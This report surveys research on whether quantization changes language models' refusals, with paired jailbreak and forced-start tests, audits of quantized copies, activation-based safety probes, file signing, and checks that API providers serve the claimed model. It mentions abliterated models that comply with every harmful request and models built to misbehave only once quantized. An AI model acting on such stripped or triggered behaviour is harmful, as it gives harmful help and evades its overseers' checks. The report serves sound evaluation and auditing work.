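Two 4-bit copies of the same model can contain quite different errors, because there are many ways to round. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's outputs as little as possible. MXFP4 uses unevenly spaced values. Q4_K_M, a common choice for GGUF files, has its own scheme.

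### Lost refusals and gained refusals

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that disagree about how quantization affects safety. One found that moderate quantization may make models more resistant to jailbreaks, another that it makes them more resistant to some attacks and less resistant to others, and a third that it can weaken safety training.

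Studies can also reach different conclusions because they count results differently. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave six models 100 harmful prompts. After 4-bit quantization, each model complied with between 2 and 10 prompts that it had refused at 16 bits. They conclude that compression "systematically degrades guardrails".

But they also report how many answers changed in either direction. Across the six models, quantization removed 34 refusals and added 46, and only Gemma 2 2B refused less often overall. For Llama 3.2 1B, 21 answers changed and only 5 were lost refusals, so the other 16 must have been new refusals. The counts are rough because the program treated any answer containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, but lost refusals alone still can't show whether a model has become less safe.

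### Kaya's paired test

Kaya (November 2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the net change between three models of 3 to 4 billion weights and their quantized copies, comparing them prompt by prompt. A judge model read each answer and decided whether it did what the prompt asked.

Kaya used two tests. In the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests and continued from the first eight tokens of a compliant answer written by an abliterated copy of the same model. This test is sensitive to weakened refusals because models refuse least reliably once a compliant answer has begun. In the free start, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own answers.

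Kaya first checked how much the answers change when the model has barely changed. Running the same weights twice gave identical text. An 8-bit copy, which predicts text almost as well as the original, gave identical answers to only 7% to 35% of the forced-start prompts, depending on the model. The judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. A deployer therefore learns very little from finding a few prompts that only the quantized copy answers.

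| Model | Forced start, 8-bit | Forced start, 4-bit | Jailbreaks, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.7 | **+6.2** | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | **−10.3** |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The table shows the change in compliance in percentage points, with the two reliable 4-bit shifts in bold. They have opposite signs.

With a forced start, Qwen2.5 3B gave harmful answers to 18.0% of requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. The labels differed on 101 of the 562 prompts. Only the 4-bit copy gave a harmful answer on 68 of these, and only the original did on the other 33, for a net rise of 6.2 points. If rounding had no overall effect, a split this uneven would arise in about 2 of 1,000 such studies, even after correcting for the three models tested.

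Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of answers by hand, without knowing which copy had written each answer. By these labels, the shift for Qwen2.5 3B was 19.4 points. Much of the gap between Kaya's labels and the judge's comes from a limit of 128 tokens per answer. Many answers opened like a refusal, began to comply and then hit the limit. Kaya counted these as harmful, but the judge tended to count an answer as harmful only if it included the harmful content itself.

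The human estimate is also imprecise. The direction of the shift is well supported, but the 95% interval for its size runs from 6 to 33 points. Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither answer harmful, so each of those 25 represents about 16 prompts.

Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its 8-bit copy barely differed from the original. The 4-bit copy seems to have become more likely to refuse prompts written in a jailbreak style, without getting better at detecting harm. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in that style, compared with 9.5% for the original, but refused ordinary harmless requests about as often.

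The final test needs fresh prompts, as the results for Qwen3 4B show. Its 4-bit copy complied with an initial set of 200 jailbreaks 10 percentage points more often than the original did. On 400 new jailbreaks the difference was 3.8 points, which was no longer statistically significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

### Changes of the same size in a different pattern

A 4-bit copy might behave differently from the original because of the size of the change to its weights alone, in which case any change of that size would have the same effect. To test this, Kaya added fake rounding errors as large as the real ones to the original weights.

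In the earlier example, rounding changed 0.12 to 0.10 and 0.24 to 0.25. A mirror copy reverses each error, giving 0.14 and 0.23. A shuffled copy moves the same errors to different weights in the group, and a random copy replaces them with noise of the same overall size. Kaya also made copies with half or twice the real error.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
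|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The shifts grow almost in proportion to the real rounding error and change sign when it does, while the shifts from shuffled and random errors average close to zero. The direction of each shift therefore depends on the pattern of rounding. This helps explain why earlier studies disagree, since each tested its own set of rounding errors.

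The evidence is weaker for Llama. Its three shuffled copies shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, averaging almost half the real shift, while its three random copies all shifted upwards. Six copies are too few to show how widely such shifts vary. Neither mirror copy differed significantly from the original on its own, although each clearly differed from the real 4-bit copy.

### Why bits and likelihood don't predict the shift

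A common way to check a quantized copy is to measure how well it still predicts text. Kaya measured how much less probability each copy assigned to the original model's answers to 200 harmless prompts than the original did. In the table, a likelihood loss of 0 means no change, and larger numbers are worse.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5 3B likelihood loss | Qwen2.5 3B shift | Llama 3.2 3B likelihood loss | Llama 3.2 3B shift |
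|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | 9.335 (failed) | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |

The default format and AWQ use the same number of bits, but only the default shifted Llama. MXFP4 had the largest likelihood loss of any working format in both models but barely changed Qwen's forced-start behaviour. Q4_K_M shifted neither model reliably. Its extra half bit doesn't explain this, because another format with 5 bits per weight shifted Qwen by 4.1 points.

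A likelihood check can also miss a shift completely. The Llama copy with half the real rounding error had a likelihood loss of 0.005, probably too small for a routine check to detect, but its jailbreak compliance rate was 5.8 points lower than the original's.

When Wee and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, including its activations, the method with the best perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) did not score highest on multiple-choice safety questions. It had a perplexity of 8.29 and scored 57.5, while their own method had a slightly worse perplexity of 8.41 but scored 60.1. However, perplexity and safety scores mostly improved together across the other methods they tested, and answering a safety question correctly is not the same as refusing a harmful request. Kaya's results are more direct evidence that a likelihood check isn't enough.

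A model can also be built to behave well at full precision and misbehave only once quantized, as earlier work cited by Kaya showed.

### An audit of 45 quantized copies

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested more formats than Kaya. The audit covers six models with 1 to 7 billion weights and 45 quantized copies of them. Kadadekar tested each copy on ordinary tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, and on refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

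A quantized copy's performance on ordinary tasks does not seem to be a reliable guide to its safety, so it can't replace the safety tests. Kadadekar paired each measure of quality with each measure of safety and checked whether they rose and fell together across the quantized copies of each model. In all 36 pairings, the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others.

Kadadekar calls a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusals of harmful requests fall by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, and one more nearly did. The most extreme was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, which refused 68 points less often than the original. Its quality score, based on how closely its answers match reference answers, rose by 8 points.

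| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers | Rejected for deployment | Largest change in refusals, by judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus 1 near | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

The first six formats are GGUF, and the number after the Q is roughly the number of bits. Seven of the nine hidden dangers are AWQ or GPTQ copies, which use 4 bits. The Q4_K_M copies also use about 4 bits, but their refusals changed by less than 3 points, which agrees with Kaya's results for that format.

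Borderline cases depend on how Kadadekar counted refusals. The "hidden danger" labels use a direct count of refusals, while the last column uses the judge model's labels. The Q3_K_S copy counts as a hidden danger because its direct count fell by 13.6 points, but the judge's labels show no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S copy. For a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, the two methods differed by 65 points. Both methods show the largest losses in AWQ and GPTQ copies, so the main finding doesn't depend on which method is used.

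The two studies disagree about AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that both copies' refusal rates were over 20 percentage points lower than the original's. Kaya found that the AWQ copy complied about as often as the original and the GPTQ copy complied less often. Kadadekar measured refusals with mostly plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different software to make the copies, so files with the same format name had different rounding errors. A deployer can't assume that a copy is safe or unsafe because it is in AWQ or GPTQ format.

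Kadadekar also proposes a screening score based on how a model words its refusals. When a copy refused less often than the original, its remaining refusals tended to be longer and to begin in more varied ways. The score flagged all ten dangerous or nearly dangerous copies and put 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the score's features and thresholds using these same copies. The score also requires the model's answers to harmful prompts, and a deployer who has those answers can compare the refusal rates directly.

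### JADR and the words a model is ready to say

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), a method designed to compare quantized or fine-tuned models with their originals. JADR examines a model just before it begins to answer, which saves the time needed to generate and grade hundreds of answers.

JADR uses the Jacobian lens, a recent technique for translating activations into words. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the lens's target as information that a model doesn't output but could if asked. For example, a model might have the word "illegal" ready while it reads a request, even if it never writes the word.

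To build the lens, the researchers run 100 ordinary texts through the model. At each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations, both for the same token and for later ones. The averages form a matrix called the Jacobian. Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and raising the first by 1 raises the final activation by (2, 0.5) on average. The lens then translates an activation of (3, 0) into a final activation of (6, 1.5).

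The model already has a matrix that turns final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying it to the translated activation ranks the tokens that the model is ready to output, now or later in its answer. JADR keeps the top 100 tokens from each layer's ranking at the last token of the prompt.

It then counts how many of these tokens belong to each of six groups of words, in English, Chinese and Russian:

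| Group | Example words | Words in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | unsafe, cannot, illegal, apologize | 170 |
| Compliance | sure, here, step, provide | 47 |
| Evasion | bypass, hidden, conceal | 49 |
| Softening | however, although, instead | 16 |
| Hedging | usually, possible, maybe | 22 |
| Harm | weapon, malware, poison | 84 |

Prosvirnin and colleagues added up the safety words across all layers for each of 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. In Qwen3 4B, the average total was 442 for the harmful prompts and 72 for the harmless ones.

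SafetyAUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a higher total than a randomly chosen harmless one. The calculation is the same as for AUROC, but it compares prompts within one model, whereas the AUROC figures for other audits compare models. Suppose three harmful prompts have totals of 400, 310 and 90, and four harmless ones have 120, 70, 50 and 30. The first two harmful prompts each outrank all four harmless ones, and the third outranks three. The harmful prompt ranks higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so SafetyAUC is 0.92. If quantization lowers only the harmful totals, to 380, 100 and 60, those prompts outrank 4, 3 and 2 harmless ones, and SafetyAUC falls to 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75.

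### JADR's results at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Prosvirnin and colleagues tested six models at 16 bits (BF16), 8 bits (INT8) and 4 bits (INT4). They also had the models answer the harmful prompts and used a grading model to judge how many answers were harmful.

| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
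| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 89.8% | 87.5% |

At 16 bits, SafetyAUC clearly separates the abliterated model from the rest. AMS did this less well, and passed the abliterated Gemma that complied with every harmful request. One possible reason is that JADR's safety words include "cannot" and "apologize", which are more typical of refusing than of recognizing danger. JADR may therefore be partly measuring whether the model is about to refuse.

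The model with extra safety training had a high SafetyAUC, but the grading model classified its answers to over a third of the prompts as harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect grading errors. This version of Qwen learned to avoid plain refusals, so it typically points out that a request is illegal and then offers an alternative, which the grading model may misclassify as harmful help.

The quantization results don't show that JADR can detect a loss of safety, because no model gave more harmful answers at 4 bits than at 16. SafetyAUC hardly changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it fell noticeably only for Qwen3 1.7B, by 0.041, but that model's share of harmful answers also fell slightly. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that internal changes can appear before behaviour gets worse, but these results don't show whether the drop for Qwen3 1.7B was an early warning or a false alarm.

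The abliterated model's refusal rate was zero at both 16 and 4 bits, although their paper also says that 4-bit quantization partly restored refusals. Its SafetyAUC rose from 0.593 to 0.679 because the average number of safety words available fell more for harmless prompts, from 19.1 to 13.5, than for harmful ones, from 18.5 to 15.2.

JADR has a second measure, called safety headroom, which falls when compliance words become more common on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones:

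safety headroom = SafetyAUC − (ComplianceAUC − 0.5)

ComplianceAUC is calculated in the same way as SafetyAUC, but with compliance words. For Qwen3 4B, quantizing to 4 bits raised it from 0.497 to 0.545 and lowered headroom from 0.976 to 0.924. Prosvirnin and colleagues recommend holding back a copy if either SafetyAUC or headroom falls by a statistically significant amount, but they give no confidence intervals for the changes in headroom. Headroom fell at 4 bits for Gemma and all three ordinary Qwen models, though none of them gave more harmful answers. Words such as "here" and "provide" also appear in polite refusals, so a change in wording could lower headroom without any loss of safety.

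### Stable scores and unstable refusals

Quantization also has little effect on AMS, which measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless prompts. Messenger found that quantizing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 4 bits lowered its separation score for harmful content from 5.67 to 5.42, or 4.4%, the largest change across the three concepts. The uncensored Dolphin 2.9 scored 1.32 at both 16 and 4 bits, so it still failed.

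This suggests that a deployer can save memory by running AMS on a 4-bit copy and still get about the same score. But the drift figure comes from one model, in an earlier round of tests for which Messenger calculated no intervals. Messenger also didn't report whether the quantized copies still refused harmful requests, so a stable score doesn't show that they did.

AMS's comparison of refusal directions would probably have passed every AWQ and GPTQ copy in Kadadekar's audit, including the one that refused 68 points less often than the original. Each copy's refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, and AMS requires only 0.8. Kadadekar used different prompts to find the direction, so AMS might measure different similarities.

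Kaya instead measured how far the activation lies along the original model's refusal direction just before the answer begins. For Qwen2.5 3B with a forced start, 4-bit quantization lowered this value by 0.80, as we would expect if refusals had weakened. But the value fell further, by 1.42, on the jailbreak prompts, where compliance didn't reliably change. MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61 with a forced start without making the model more compliant.

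For Llama 3.2 3B, doubling the rounding error produced the largest drop in compliance, so the value should have risen, but it fell by 0.33. Across all the copies Kaya made, the rank correlation between movement along the direction and change in compliance was −0.44 for Qwen and −0.54 for Llama. The Llama correlation was barely statistically significant, and the Qwen correlation was not significant.

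The two measurements can also disagree because AMS measures the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. If quantization moves both groups by the same amount, the gap stays the same, but the model may refuse more or fewer requests of both kinds. The 4-bit Llama refused more jailbreaks and more harmless requests in the same style, which would fit such a shift, though Kaya didn't test this explanation.

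Messenger's result shows that one model's score is stable under quantization, and Kaya's shows that even measurable movement along the refusal direction poorly predicts behaviour. An auditor therefore has to compare the quantized copy's answers with the original's.

### A paired test for each build

A deployer who can also run the original model can adapt Kaya's design to any quantized file. The test still requires labels, because a person or an automated grader has to grade the answers.

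Whether the quantized file works at all is worth checking first. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small GGUF models, found that unusable 2-bit files can appear online without any warning. It recommends testing whether the model can define 100 common words, or measuring its perplexity, which in one broken file was about 2,400 times the normal level. Files in the same quantization format can also differ between publishers. One publisher's Q4_K_M copy of Llama 3.2 1B lost 5% of its accuracy at defining words, while every other Q4_K_M file tested for a model of at least 1 billion weights was stable.

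The test itself has five steps:

1. Download the original from its developer, and make an 8-bit copy of it as a control.
2. Collect several hundred harmful prompts, including plain requests and jailbreaks, and a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful.
3. Run every prompt through the original, the 8-bit control and the quantized file, with the same chat template and system prompt.
4. Have the same judge model grade all the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and check a sample by hand.
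5. For each set of prompts, count those on which only the quantized file complied and those on which only the original did. Then do the same for the 8-bit control.

The two counts give the shift and an approximate 95% margin of error:

shift = (only quantized − only original) ÷ number of prompts

margin = 2 × √(only quantized + only original) ÷ number of prompts

In Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama 3.2 3B, 13 of the 400 prompts worked only on the 4-bit copy, and 54 worked only on the original. The shift in compliance rate is (13 − 54) ÷ 400, or −10.3 percentage points, and the margin is 2 × √67 ÷ 400, or 4.1 points. The shift is much larger than the margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

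A small test can easily miss a shift. With 100 prompts, the same proportional shift in Qwen2.5 3B would have produced a split of about 12 to 6, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. In Kaya's tests, a copy built to reproduce Qwen's 4-bit rounding error seemed to shift by only 0.7 points on the first 150 prompts, but by 4.8 points on all 562.

For the same reason, a result close to zero doesn't prove the file is safe. The deployer should decide beforehand how large a shift it can accept, then check that the whole range, the shift plus or minus the margin, stays within that limit. Kaya used a limit of 5 points in either direction. A file that refuses many more harmless requests may also be a poor choice, even if it passes on the harmful ones.

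The quantized file should run with the settings the deployer will use. In the main tests, Kaya took each model's most likely next token, but most deployed models choose tokens partly at random. Many servers also save memory by quantizing the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that an 8-bit cache had little effect on refusals, but some models' refusal rates changed sharply with fewer bits. DeepSeek 7B refused 94% of harmful prompts with a 16-bit cache, 92% with a 4-bit one and 48% with a 3-bit one. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93% with a 16-bit cache and 96% with a 3-bit one, but only 41% with a 2-bit one.

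A downloaded file may fail because the uploader quantized an uncensored model, rather than because of rounding. To check, the deployer can quantize the original to the same format and run the same test on that copy. If it passes, the deployer can use it instead of the download. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, because no 8-bit copy in the study showed a statistically significant shift after correction.

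## Verifying that the model is the one it is said to be

Deployers need to verify a model's identity to rule out substitution and to confirm that they are comparing a checkpoint with the right reference model. Deployers who have the files can check them byte by byte, but those who can only send prompts to someone else's server have to infer which model is running from the text it returns.

### Hashes and signatures

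A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so if a deployer's copy has the hash that the developer published, the two files are identical.

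However, someone who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash posted next to it. A digital signature protects against this. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the release and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a file on the list has changed. OpenSSF (2025), a software security foundation, has a standard format for this that stores the signature in a separate file and leaves the model's files unchanged.

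An attacker can sign files too, so the deployer also has to check whose signature it is. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, ties each signature to a login identity and records it in a public log, as *Sentry* (2025) describes. For older Granite models, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to confirm that the signer's identity is an IBM email address.

A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. For example, NVIDIA's model catalogue displays a "signed" badge on its copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is NVIDIA's, so a deployer still has to trust NVIDIA to have started from Meta's files.

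### How common signing is

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM has signed Granite models since at least version 4.0. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reported that version's release in October 2025. IBM still describes signing as experimental and changed the verification procedure with version 5.0.

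*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign a whole release. When they sign only the weights, someone can alter the configuration files or the chat template and the signature will still be valid. Changing the template can affect safety because the model's refusals depend partly on it.

If a release is unsigned, the deployer can download it from the developer's own account and record the hashes. Checking the files against these hashes will reveal any later change, but it doesn't prove who made the files.

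### Why a quantized file no longer matches

Quantization changes almost the whole file, so the original's hash and signature don't apply to the copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but someone who quantizes an abliterated model can sign the result just as validly.

An auditor can check that a quantized copy came from a signed original by quantizing the original in the same way and comparing the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this was possible for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no model weights in that format, and none of the other 198 recorded everything the check requires. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but no repository fully described how its quantization program had been built. Only 19 model cards stated which release of the program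 the uploader had used.

The build matters because processors can round the same calculation differently. Suppose a processor keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.056. If it rounds after each operation, 1.69 becomes 1.7, and adding 0.056 gives 1.756, which becomes 1.8. If it does both operations at once and rounds only at the end, it gets 1.746, which becomes 1.7. In a quantization program, such differences can change the step size chosen for a group of weights.

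Liu and Tsai ran the same release of one program, with the same weights and settings, on two types of processor. The resulting files differed for three of the four quantization formats they tried. When they switched off the combined operation, the files matched for all four.

They also tried to reproduce eight files from one well-documented publisher. The model cards gave enough information to reproduce only one. After they added the rounding setting and the number format the publisher had used for each matrix, seven of the eight matched on one type of processor and five on the other. The eighth file, which was made with an older release of the program, did not match on either. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

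If an auditor accepts small differences, an attacker could hide changes among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, someone could randomly alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without exceeding the differences between honest copies. A targeted edit to the token embedding table escaped their statistical check completely.

The deployer can avoid these problems by quantizing a verified original itself. That original can also serve as the trusted reference for Hurtado's audit.

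### Fingerprints that survive conversion

A deployer that has to use someone else's conversion can compare the model's internal behaviour instead of its bytes. A model fingerprint is a set of measurements that stays similar when people quantize or fine-tune a model but differs between unrelated models.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, used refusal directions to check a model's identity. They ran about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through each model and computed the refusal direction at each of the middle layers. They then averaged these directions and scaled the result to length 1 to get the model's fingerprint. The cosine similarity of two fingerprints measures how closely related the models are. AMS makes a similar comparison with its stored baselines, but to detect tampering.

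| Modification | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.80–0.96 |
| Other fine-tuning | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67–0.79 |
| Deliberately broken safety training | about 0.5 |
| None (unrelated model) | below 0.1 |

The ranges for the first four rows cover seven original models with 2 to 70 billion weights. In a larger test, the fingerprint identified the right family, out of six, for all 76 modified models. An auditor can tell some of these families apart by file size, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Two older fingerprints that also need access to the model did equally well in a smaller comparison.

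Xu and Sheng suggest that the drop to about 0.5 could also reveal tampering with safety training, but that figure comes from only two models. Other changes can lower the similarity even further. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights removed to make it smaller scored about 0.3 when they compared it with a quantized copy.

A model can also lose its safety without a large drop in the similarity between its refusal direction and the original's. The abliterated Gemma and the quantized copies in Kadadekar's audit kept refusal directions close to their originals', even though the Gemma and some of the copies refused far less. Messenger and Kadadekar computed the directions differently from Xu and Sheng, but their results suggest that high similarity can identify a file's model family without showing that the model still refuses.

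Xu and Sheng also did not test the fingerprint against attempts to forge or erase it. The fingerprint would be most useful for catching mistakes, such as a Qwen model uploaded under a Llama name.

### Testing a hosted model with IRIS

A customer of a hosted service usually can't compute hashes or activations, and there is evidence that some services take advantage of this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that about 46% of the services failed a fingerprint check. One sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model (cited in Zhang, Zhang and Qin, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, 2026). Some of the other failures may have had innocent causes, because honest providers can run the same model with different settings.

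Zhang and colleagues' own test, IRIS, uses only the text a service returns. It prompts the model for something random, such as a coin flip, a digit or a short sequence of digits. Language models are poor at this, and each has its own biases. One model might output 7 too often, while another might rarely repeat a digit.

The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model and from possible substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The training labels record only which model wrote each answer, so nobody has to grade the answers. The classifier then scores how unusual each of the service's answers is for the claimed model.

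IRIS needs few queries to detect a provider that uses the wrong model for every request. With eight queries, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 in tests on 17 commercial and open models. Partial substitution, where the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, is harder to detect because most of the answers still come from the claimed model. For this case, IRIS counts "tells", which are answers that score above a threshold the claimed model's answers rarely exceed.

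Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of queries needed to see at least one tell:

queries = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

Here δ is the risk the auditor will accept of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q is the chance that any one of the substitute's answers reveals the substitution.

Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing a provider that substitutes another model on 10% of requests, and 42% of the substitute's answers reveal that it is a substitute. Each query then has a 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 chance of exposing the substitution. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, the auditor needs 3.00 ÷ 0.042, or 72 queries after rounding up. If the provider substitutes only 5% of requests, the auditor needs 143.

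The formula doesn't account for false alarms. If the claimed model itself produces a tell in 1 of every 1,000 answers, an auditor who flags any tell in 72 queries will wrongly accuse an honest provider about 7% of the time. To keep that below 5%, the claimed model must produce a tell in fewer than about 1 in 1,400 answers. Confirming this by Zhang and colleagues' method would take about 4,300 answers from the trusted copy with no tells.

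The large-scale test therefore used a rule that allows an honest service to produce some tells. The rule measures how often the claimed model produces tells, then checks whether the service produces them significantly more often. The test simulated dishonest services by mixing real answers from pairs of models, with 80 queries per audit.

| Share of requests substituted | Detection rate |
|---|---|
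| 0% (honest service) | 2% (false alarms) |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

At a 10% share, the test caught fewer than a third of the substitutions with 80 queries. The table also leaves out 54 of the 272 pairs of models because their answers were too similar for the test to work. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models of different sizes, and a cheaper related model is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money.

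The false positive rate also varied widely between pairs, from zero for at least half of them to 56% for one. A more careful statistical test lowered that maximum to 39%, but it also lowered the detection rate at a 30% share from 85% to 78%.

Zhang and colleagues also used IRIS to compare providers that all claimed to serve the same open-weight model. It found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and to differences in the software that runs the model. IRIS can therefore flag a provider that serves the right model but quantizes it differently or runs it on different software.

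### Allowing for honest differences with API-TAIL

Providers choose many settings that customers don't see, such as a hidden system prompt, a penalty for repetition, and the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to avoid flagging an honest provider for such choices.

The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, so the test suits open-weight models. The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the service, then runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising it is. A token's surprise is higher when the model considered it less likely. The score compares an answer's total surprise with what the model would expect of its own writing:

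score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If an answer's total surprise is 68, and the expected total under the model is 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the answer's score is (68 − 50) ÷ 5 = 3.6.

A high temperature makes all of a provider's answers more surprising. API-TAIL corrects for this by finding the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero. If a substitute model wrote a few of the answers, those should still have high scores after the correction, so API-TAIL counts the answers that score above 3.

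To set the limit, Mei and colleagues generated answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 combinations of settings. For each combination, they found the count that audits of the claimed model exceed at most 5% of the time, then used the highest of these counts. For long answers from Qwen3.8 27B, a service failed if its count exceeded 5 out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on 26 apparently honest services. In repeated audits of 200 answers, no service failed more than 6.9% of the time. When they left out the settings that discourage repetition, the Qwen developer's own service failed 27% of the time on short answers. They classified services as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short test of the temperature setting, so the false positive rates are valid only if none of the 26 was secretly using another model.

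To measure detection, they replaced 10% of the claimed model's answers with real answers from a substitute. Each audit again used 200 answers.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.6 27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.6 27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
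| Qwen3.8 27B | Qwen3.8 Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 100% |

API-TAIL easily detects substitutes from other model families but is poor at detecting the previous release of the same model. The 0% detection rate is the most worrying result because more queries barely helped. With 400 answers, a quarter of them from the substitute, the rate was still only 7%. The same older model was much easier to detect when an outside provider served it, so how a provider runs a substitute can make it harder to detect.

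An API-TAIL audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics card. But the method is designed to tolerate some changes that could affect safety, such as 4-bit weights. The substitute models used to test it also did not include an abliterated copy of the claimed model. API-TAIL might miss such a copy because it answers ordinary prompts much like the original.

### Checking coding agents with CertClaim

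A coding agent is a model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that tests designed for simpler services often flag honest coding-agent providers as dishonest. One such test, IRIS, rejected every honest service that ran Qwen3.5 27B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

CertClaim starts with a list of configurations a provider may use to serve the model, such as with reasoning on or off. The lists in these tests had six to nine entries. The auditor runs coding tasks on the real model in each configuration, then gives similar tasks to the service.

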